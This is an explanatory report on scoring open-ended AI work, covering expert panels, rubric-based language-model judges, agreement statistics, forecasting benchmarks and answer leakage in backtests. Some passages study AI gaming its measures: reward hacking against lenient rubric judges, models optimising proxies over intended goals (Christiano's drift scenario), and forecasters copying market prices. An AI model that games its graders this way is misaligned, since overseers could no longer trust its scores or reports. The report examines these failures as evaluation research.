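# Scoring Open-Ended AI Work: Later Outcomes, Expert Panels, Replication and Language-Model Judges

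## What counts as ground truth for open-ended work

Open-ended work has many acceptable results and no answer key or program that can check it. A medical recommendation, a research report and a forecast of next year's inflation are all open-ended on the day someone delivers them. Sums and code that only has to pass a fixed set of tests are not. People who give open-ended work to AI systems can judge the results by waiting to see what happens, asking qualified people, repeating the work to see whether its claims hold, or having a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) grade them.

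The question has become more pressing because AI has improved fastest on work that is easy to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their first tests had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

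### One report, four scores

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to move its patients with hard-to-control high blood pressure from drug A to drug B, and someone has to judge how good the system's report is. The system reads the published trials, re-analyses the data from one of them and writes ten pages. It recommends the switch and gives a 70% probability that a large ongoing trial will find fewer strokes on drug B.

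The hospital could use delayed resolution, which means scoring an answer only after the result it concerns is known. The trial will show in two years whether the forecast was right, however fluently it was written, but the hospital will have made its decision by then. One result is also weak evidence about a forecaster, because an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. The trial can't be used to score most of the rest of the report, such as how fairly it describes the side effects. If the hospital switches, it can follow its own patients, but it can't observe how the same patients would have fared on drug A.

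Three cardiologists could read the report this week. They might notice that it omits patients with kidney disease, which the trial's main result would probably never reveal. They could give marks or make pairwise comparisons, in which a grader sees two pieces of work and says which is better. If they prefer the AI's report to a junior doctor's in 14 of 20 pairs, the AI's win rate is 70%. A win rate measures only relative quality, so both reports in a pair could be dangerous. A panel also misses whatever cardiologists as a group don't yet know or have got wrong.

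When a report recommends a research direction instead of a drug, expert opinion may be the only way to judge it for years. METR's staff acted as the expert panel when they had models design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a story from MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. That bar is the staff's own judgement, and only using an evaluation would show whether it measures anything worth knowing.

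A replication tests a claim again with new data. Rerunning the same analysis on the same data is called reproduction, and it catches mistakes in the calculation but not a fluke in the data. Suppose the report's re-analysis found that drug B works especially well in patients over seventy. Someone could look for the same effect in another hospital's records. If the effect appears again, that is evidence for the claim that no reader could have got from the report alone. It doesn't show whether the claim was worth making or whether the recommendation follows from it.

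A language-model judge could grade the report in seconds, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one task that a grader marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, uses a typical formula. It adds the weights of the desirable features that are present to the weights of the undesirable features that are absent, then divides by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. A rubric for the blood pressure report might assign 5 to stating the dose, 3 to warning about kidney disease and −2 to citing a trial that does not exist. A report that states the dose, omits the warning and cites no invented trial then scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2 because it also cites no invented trial. Anything the rubric's writer did not think of does not affect the score. The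 judge can also misapply the criteria, and it normally sees only the text, with no patient or trial result to check it against.

### Ground truth and proxies

In this report, ground truth means the verdict someone checks a score against, whether that is a later outcome, an expert panel's judgement or a replication. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it can rise without any improvement in what they want.

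The same verdict can be ground truth for one purpose and a proxy for another. The cardiologists' opinion is ground truth for an engineer who wants to know whether a language-model judge grades as doctors do. For a patient who wants to avoid a stroke, it is a proxy, though probably a decent one. So a statement such as "the judge is 90% accurate" is incomplete without the reference used to measure it. Mahmoud and colleagues check a cheap judge against a panel of three leading language models from different companies, which they call "a stronger reference, not ground truth". A mistake that all three models share would go unnoticed.

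Developers tend to optimise for scores that are fast and cheap to produce because training requires so many of them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. The medical training runs in the Scale AI study went through 12,519 prompts five times. A physician who spent ten minutes grading one answer per prompt on each pass would need more than 10,000 hours. Developers therefore use scores that a machine can produce, often the cheapest available. Mahmoud and colleagues give expense as part of the reason weak judges remain a common choice.

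AI progress seems to have sped up where work is easy to score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that progress accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. It cautions that the same may not be true of tasks without such a check. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm and reinforcement learning is harder to apply.

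A proxy also becomes less reliable when people select or train heavily on it. Suppose someone asks for 100 drafts of the blood pressure report and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality plus the judge's error. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from draft to draft, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is error. Training on the judge's scores makes this worse, because it changes the model so that later drafts contain more of whatever the judge overrates. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which people use a metric to improve a system and keep going until further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. A judge's agreement with experts before training is therefore a poor guide to its agreement afterwards.

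*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) did much to shape the current worry in AI safety that measurable goals will displace intended ones. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure, and Christiano argued that machine learning widens that difference because it is so good at finding whatever scores well. He wrote that it will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", and that society could drift into a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as systems push measured goals far past the point where those goals track what anyone wants. He doubted that failure would come from a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers. In the comments, he gave the example that developers might train systems to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman, another writer on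 AI risk, replied that such halfway states are unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Why the test needs a score from outside training

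Part of that disagreement is about whether people would notice the drift. Researchers can test a small version of this question by giving a model some instructions that are easy to measure (cite at least ten trials, stay under 3,000 words) and some that are hard to measure (weigh the evidence fairly, include what a doctor needs and leave out the rest), then checking whether it tries as hard to follow the second kind as the first.

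A high score on the measure used to train a model doesn't show that the model does the work well. Suppose the report-writing system was trained with a rubric. It may have learned to write what doctors need, which the rubric happens to credit, or it may have learned to write whatever the rubric credits. We would expect a high rubric score in either case, so the score isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. To distinguish them, we need a measurement on which they predict different results, so it must be one that wasn't used in training. For example, a panel of physicians who have never seen the rubric could choose which report they would rather use.

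A low mark from the physicians would still be ambiguous, since the model may be unable to weigh evidence. But if the physicians' opinion of the model fell during training while its rubric score rose, inability is a poor explanation, because the earlier version did better.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a study like this with language models in place of the physicians. One judge supplied the reward during training, and a panel of three graded the same answers on the same rubrics only for evaluation, so any difference between the two scores had to come from the judge. To find out what the rubrics left out, they had other judges compare answers without one. They found differences of both kinds. The study is limited because every grader was a language model, and they may all favor the same kinds of answers. An outside score can also lose its independence without anyone training on it directly. If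 a developer tries twenty training recipes and ships the one that physicians rated highest, the developer has also selected on a proxy, the physicians' ratings, though far less strongly than thousands of training steps would.

### Measuring agreement between graders

A panel's verdict is only as useful as its members' ability to agree, and people test language-model judges by their agreement with a panel. The usual statistics can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose a physician and a language-model judge each mark the same 100 rubric criteria:

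| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Physician: not met** | 5 | 5 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the two graders give the same verdict, here (85 + 5) / 100 = 90%. Because each grader says "met" in 90% of cases, they would agree often even if neither had read the report. Two graders who marked at random at those rates would both say "met" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree in 82% of cases by chance.

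Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. The same 90% agreement can therefore come from a mediocre judge or a good one, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. If both graders had marked half the criteria as met and still agreed on 90% of all the criteria, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

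The F1 score measures agreement on one verdict at a time, with one grader as the reference. A missing kidney warning, for example, would be graded "not met". The judge and the physician each gave that verdict 10 times and agreed on 5. Precision is the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that the physician also gave, and recall is the share of the physician's that the judge also gave, so both are 0.5. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is also 0.5 here. A low value for either one pulls F1 down. A judge that flagged only two of the ten omissions, both correctly, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. For "met", the F1 in the table is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.72, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the panel members in the Scale AI study reached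 a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 against human graders in medicine and science, which is about the level of agreement between human graders.

Percentage agreement and kappa also don't show the direction of the errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the weaker judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, matched the panel's majority on 61.9% of medical criteria. It gave credit that the panel withheld in 37.1% of cases, and withheld credit that the panel gave in only 1.0%. Random grading errors mostly add noise, but a model in training can exploit a grader that errs towards generosity.

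### Scoring probabilities

The report's 70% forecast needs a different kind of score, because a single outcome can't show whether 70% was right. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the trial finds fewer strokes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 90%, 70% and 20% to three events that all happened would score (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

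Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. With a true probability of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. If only 50 of 100 such events happen, the forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If half of 100 questions resolve as yes, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who answers 90% to fifty of them, 45 of which resolve as yes, and 10% to the rest, 5 of which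 resolve as yes, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09.

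## Forecasts scored after the event

The most trustworthy way to score a forecast is to record the probability before anyone knows the outcome and score it afterward. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard because a system can't have seen an answer that doesn't exist yet, whereas a test on past events can leak the answer in many ways. Two live tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with very good human forecasters. By 2026, neither test showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters.

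### How a live test works

The organisers first write a question and a resolution rule that sets out what counts as yes, by what date and according to which source. One FutureEval question was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the document that registers shares for a US stock market listing, before 15 March 2026. Even this question needs a detailed rule, because companies can submit a draft confidentially before filing publicly. Forecasters then give their probabilities by a deadline. When the outcome is known, the organisers record it, compute the scores and annul any question whose rule turned out not to fit what happened.

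The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave that name to the most accurate two percent of forecasters in a US intelligence tournament, and Good Judgment has since certified others, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from four platforms where people bet on or forecast the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, notes that forecasters also see the platform's price (the crowd's probability) from ten days before their forecasts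 are due.

A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough questions have resolved to make its rank stable. A preliminary leaderboard typically ranks it after about ten days, but only on dataset questions.

The superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores would partly reflect whose questions were easier. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 50% on one question and 10% on another, and neither event happened, the market's Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01. A forecaster who said 40% on the first, harder question gets 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, while one who said 20% on the second gets 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Lower is better, so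 the forecaster with the worse raw score comes out ahead. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench has to estimate their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids this problem in FutureEval by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 season, 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and combined the professionals' forecasts the same way. If it had chosen the bots by their scores on the shared 99 questions, the selection would have partly reflected luck on those questions.

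FutureEval compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. When the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't.

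### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In late 2025, superforecasters still led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. Extending the trend gave a projected parity date of November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

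In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts and uses another to weigh their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind ran from 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries on the preliminary board ranked above them on dataset questions. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

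FutureEval's results changed later and more abruptly. The earlier scores and intervals below come from Metaculus, and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
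| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1, worked out from p = 0.935 |

There was no sign of progress over the first four seasons, but then most of the gap closed. The change from spring to summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

In spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual Pros also did better that season than the team scores suggest, as nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer only four of ten did. Combining bots helps up to a point. The ten best bots combined nearly matched the Pros in summer, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

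The Metaculus Cup, a third competition with similar results, ranks people and AI systems together on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer edition. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks the best models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't.

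### How many questions a comparison needs

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because a small test would miss a real gap too. To see how small is too small, suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better by d Brier points on average. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from question to question, then the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (at the usual 5% level, two-sided) is

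n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

For d we can use the 0.017 gap of late 2025. We have to assume a value for s, and 0.15 seems reasonable because it is about what we would get if the two forecasters typically disagreed by 15 percentage points on questions that could go either way. Then n = 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.000289, or about 610 questions. We would need about 270 questions if s were 0.10, and nearly 1,100 if it were 0.20.

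Dominus's figures allow a rough check. The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, with a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies a standard deviation near 0.065, which would cut the number of questions required to about 115. But the superforecasters had seen a recent price before they answered and probably stayed near it, so 0.065 is likely too low for two forecasters who work separately.

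ForecastBench also can't compare humans and AI systems question by question, because the two groups share no questions. Having AI systems answer more questions therefore doesn't reduce the error from the human side. With 57 market questions, the human margin has a standard error of about 0.0086. Even if we knew an AI system's margin exactly, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of 0.024 or more on market questions. The comparison should be more precise on dataset questions, because the human side has 521 resolved ones.

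FutureEval's spring interval implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. With 99 questions, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points, so the 20-point gap of mid-2025 was easy to see. Confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take some 1,650 questions. Collecting that many would take more than five years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, and the bots tested would be long out of date by then.

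These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, but forecasts on ten questions about one conflict or one central bank tend to be right or wrong together. With groups of ten questions and a correlation of only 0.1 between scores within each group, the 610 would become about 1,160. So the two tests are good evidence that the large human lead of 2025 is gone, but they can't show which side is slightly ahead.

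### An old baseline and questions that can be looked up

Good Judgment has been the sharpest critic of the parity claim. It sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check most of its points against the benchmark's documents.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. They worked largely alone and with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round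 for autumn 2026. However, the human score is already the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually better than a typical member's forecast. One reader commented on an earlier FRI post that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd.

The most useful reply comes from FutureEval, where the Pros answered the same questions in the same months as the bots. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and quoted Metaculus's finding that Pros led "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September, showed a margin of 1.25 points.

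The difficulty adjustment could still favour one side if beating the market is easier on some questions than on others. Dominus tested this and found that the average forecaster does best against the market when the price is near 50%, but reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the wider pool changed their score by only 0.0006. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown an index on which higher is better. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the average difficulty used to scale the index had changed. Scores can therefore be compared within the same day but not between different months.

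Good Judgment's other main complaint is that dataset questions favour a system that can look up many data series quickly. FRI accepts this but considers market questions a better test of judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are lookup questions too, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Paleka and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2025. In the breakdown they reproduce, 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database of armed conflicts, and the dataset questions followed a few templates.

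FutureEval gives this objection some support. In spring the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, though only 21 questions were numerical. The shortage of conditional questions, such as how many strokes patients would have if a hospital switched drugs, may be a bigger gap for people who want advice. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that FRI tested such questions about a year earlier and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. FRI is preparing a new test.

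### Copying the market

An AI system can score well on prediction-market questions with little forecasting of its own, by repeating the crowd's probability. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes a claim to match human forecasters circular. Leaving the crowd's probability out of the prompt is not enough, because a system could find the human forecasts through search, or its training data might include them. The researchers suggest giving every system the crowd's probability and measuring how much each one improves on it.

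There are signs that some AI systems copy market prices. Good Judgment points to an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Cassi openly uses the market price. In the version of its system that Bastani and colleagues describe, a model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market and may adjust it. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half of the 0.017 gap that then separated AI from superforecasters.

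Dominus did roughly what Paleka and colleagues had proposed and worked out the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price in the prompt unchanged. The analysis calls this the copier line. On the leaderboard's index, in August 2026, market questions looked like this:

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| FRI's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
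| FRI's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

FRI's baseline models did barely better than chance without the market price, and when given the price they did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copies the price.

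Dominus's headline result is less favorable, with 442 of 527 tested entries significantly worse than the market and none significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. But the benchmark sets zero at the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entry that matched the price in the prompt could therefore still count as worse than the market. The copier line is the fairer comparison for systems that didn't look up a newer price.

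Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat that baseline by a similar margin. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some cited them in their reasoning, so copying can't explain why the two are level. Copying does matter for questions that have no market. A hospital that asks about its own patients has no price to start from, so ForecastBench's market score is weak evidence of how well a system would do there.

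Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is the September 2025 cut, to which superforecasters gave a 100% probability and the market a probability in the low 90s. That advantage is small, because if the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 100% would have scored 1 if there had been no cut.

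### Luck and correlated bets

With hundreds of entries, some will do well by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who wrote in an FRI survey that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." For example, if twenty systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters and their luck was independent, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would look significantly better at the 5% level.

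Dominus reaches a similar result from the data. About 90 forecasters plausibly had no true edge over the market, and chance alone would make about two of them look better than the market. The two that did were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus still takes their individual p-values (0.004 and 0.017) seriously because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but is weaker for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it was already at the top, partly on the same questions.

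Luck is unlikely to explain the wider pattern, because systems from several companies reached the superforecasters' level within months of each other, and FutureEval's bots did so on different questions. But luck may have affected the order of the top systems, so their exact ranking is unreliable. Testing the leading systems on a new set of questions would remove most of this uncertainty.

The problem gets worse when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues use the example of the 2024 US election, a few weeks before the vote. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and 40 policy questions each have a 90% chance of yes if one party wins and 10% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% to all 40 and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler assumes that the first party will win and says 90% to all 40. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that party wins and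 0.73 if it loses, for an average of 0.41. This average is much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but the gambler still beats every honest forecaster half the time.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a prize for first place doesn't. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had deliberately arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether language models do this, since the models' forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. Even without such intent, if hundreds of systems lean in different directions, one that happened to lean towards the actual winner of an election will rank first. Adding more questions from the same months won't help much, because the same election affects them too. It is better to score systems over several separate periods.

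### One surprise, and what counts as solved

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Smithsonian Magazine reports that on 8 September, OpenAI shared its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and that the company had checked it with the proof language Lean. A formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed on 20 November.

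If the event counts as having happened, the 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Over 100 questions, this one surprise raises the average by 0.009, about half the ForecastBench gap of late 2025. Over the superforecasters' 57 market questions, it would have added 0.016, nearly the whole gap. Logarithmic scores penalize such a miss more heavily. On FutureEval's scale, a team that said 5% would lose 139 points to a team that said 20%. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 1.4 points, more than the Pros' lead in spring.

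A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence about a forecaster than one such miss. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Evidently, a forecaster can have an excellent average score over hundreds of questions about elections and share prices and still forecast AI poorly.

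Skill at predicting rare events also improves an average Brier score only slightly. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with a 5% base rate and 50 toss-ups. Predicting the rare events perfectly improves the score on those questions by only 0.0475. A forecaster with no skill at predicting rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups gains 0.10 on those questions and has the better average overall.

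Whether an event counts as having happened depends on the resolution rule. For one question on FRI's expert panel, a problem counts as solved once the Clay Institute has said so. According to MathWorld's summary, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, describes the Riemann announcement as having "enormous historic significance" and defends the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation. Because of the two-year wait, neither proof can count under FRI's rule before late 2028. An older question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires that the result be published in a peer-reviewed journal and that the AI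 worked independently. A check in Lean doesn't satisfy the first condition, and people could argue for a long time about the second. OpenAI's solution has already set off a dispute over credit.

The same 5% forecast can therefore score 0.9025 under one reasonable rule and 0.0025 under another. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run FRI's panel, noticed the two-year wait in the rules and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. His 2% will almost certainly score 0.0004, even though AI solved the mathematics in 2026. Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". That is true of it as a forecast about mathematics, but it would score 0.0049 under the Clay rule.

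## Ways to avoid waiting for the outcome

Developers want scores quickly because they try many small changes and need to know which ones help. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". Its agent was then first among 163 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament, but the company had used already resolved questions for most of the work behind its rankings. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, could run an agent five times on each of 400 past questions in one to three hours, for about $250.

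Murphy's test was a backtest, which means asking a model about past events while trying to hide the outcomes from it. A backtest assumes that the model has no information a forecaster couldn't have had on the date of the question. Questions that won't resolve for decades, or ever, have no past answers to test on, so researchers instead compare forecasters with each other, look for contradictions between forecasts or build simulated worlds.

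### How the answer leaks into a backtest

Backtests use questions that have already been settled, and that selection can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include the question, since she had died. A model could then get the answer from the year alone, without any information about her death. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a question settled by 2025 must have been settled as "no".

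At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset gave away their answers because the dataset included only questions that had resolved by January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%. If a system scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on the 10% that give away their answers, its average Brier score falls to 0.18. That improvement is larger than the 0.017 gap between AI and superforecasters in late 2025. Including only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the test date fixes the problem but leaves fewer questions.

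Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which hardly anyone would ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

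Search engines can also leak later knowledge through their ranking, even when every page they return is old. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, they got pages about US politics. One page had the wrong date, but another was an article about how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that search only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

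El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 resolved questions, searched for pages from before each question opened and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question. On Google, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer itself for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. For example, a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023, and a page that reported its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Sometimes the clue was an omission, such as a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war.

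The same study used 93 questions that each had at least one page giving away the answer. A model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as answering 50% every time. When it read only the pages with major clues, it scored 0.108. The difference probably overstates the effect of leaks on a typical backtest, where the revealing pages are mixed with many others and some questions have none.

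Developers often try to prevent leaks from a model's memory by using questions that resolved after its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November. They couldn't confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit as early as October and the model might have guessed the date. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody adds later facts to its system prompt. Anthropic reportedly added such a fact in its Claude app, telling a model with a November 2024 cutoff who had become president in January 2025.

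### Filtering leaks and estimating what remains

Murphy used four defences against leaks from search and other tools. The system filtered searches by date, had a language model remove results with later information, limited its data tools to earlier dates and blocked pages that might contain the resolution. A second language model then checked for leaks and flagged 21 of the 1,377 results the agent had seen (1.5%), compared with 15% of all results before the language-model filter.

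The rate was only 1.5% per result, but the agent read many results per question, so at least one flagged result reached it on 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which it searched the web. The filter also removed about 30% of the clean results (577), so the agent lacked evidence that a real forecaster would have had. These errors push the score in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

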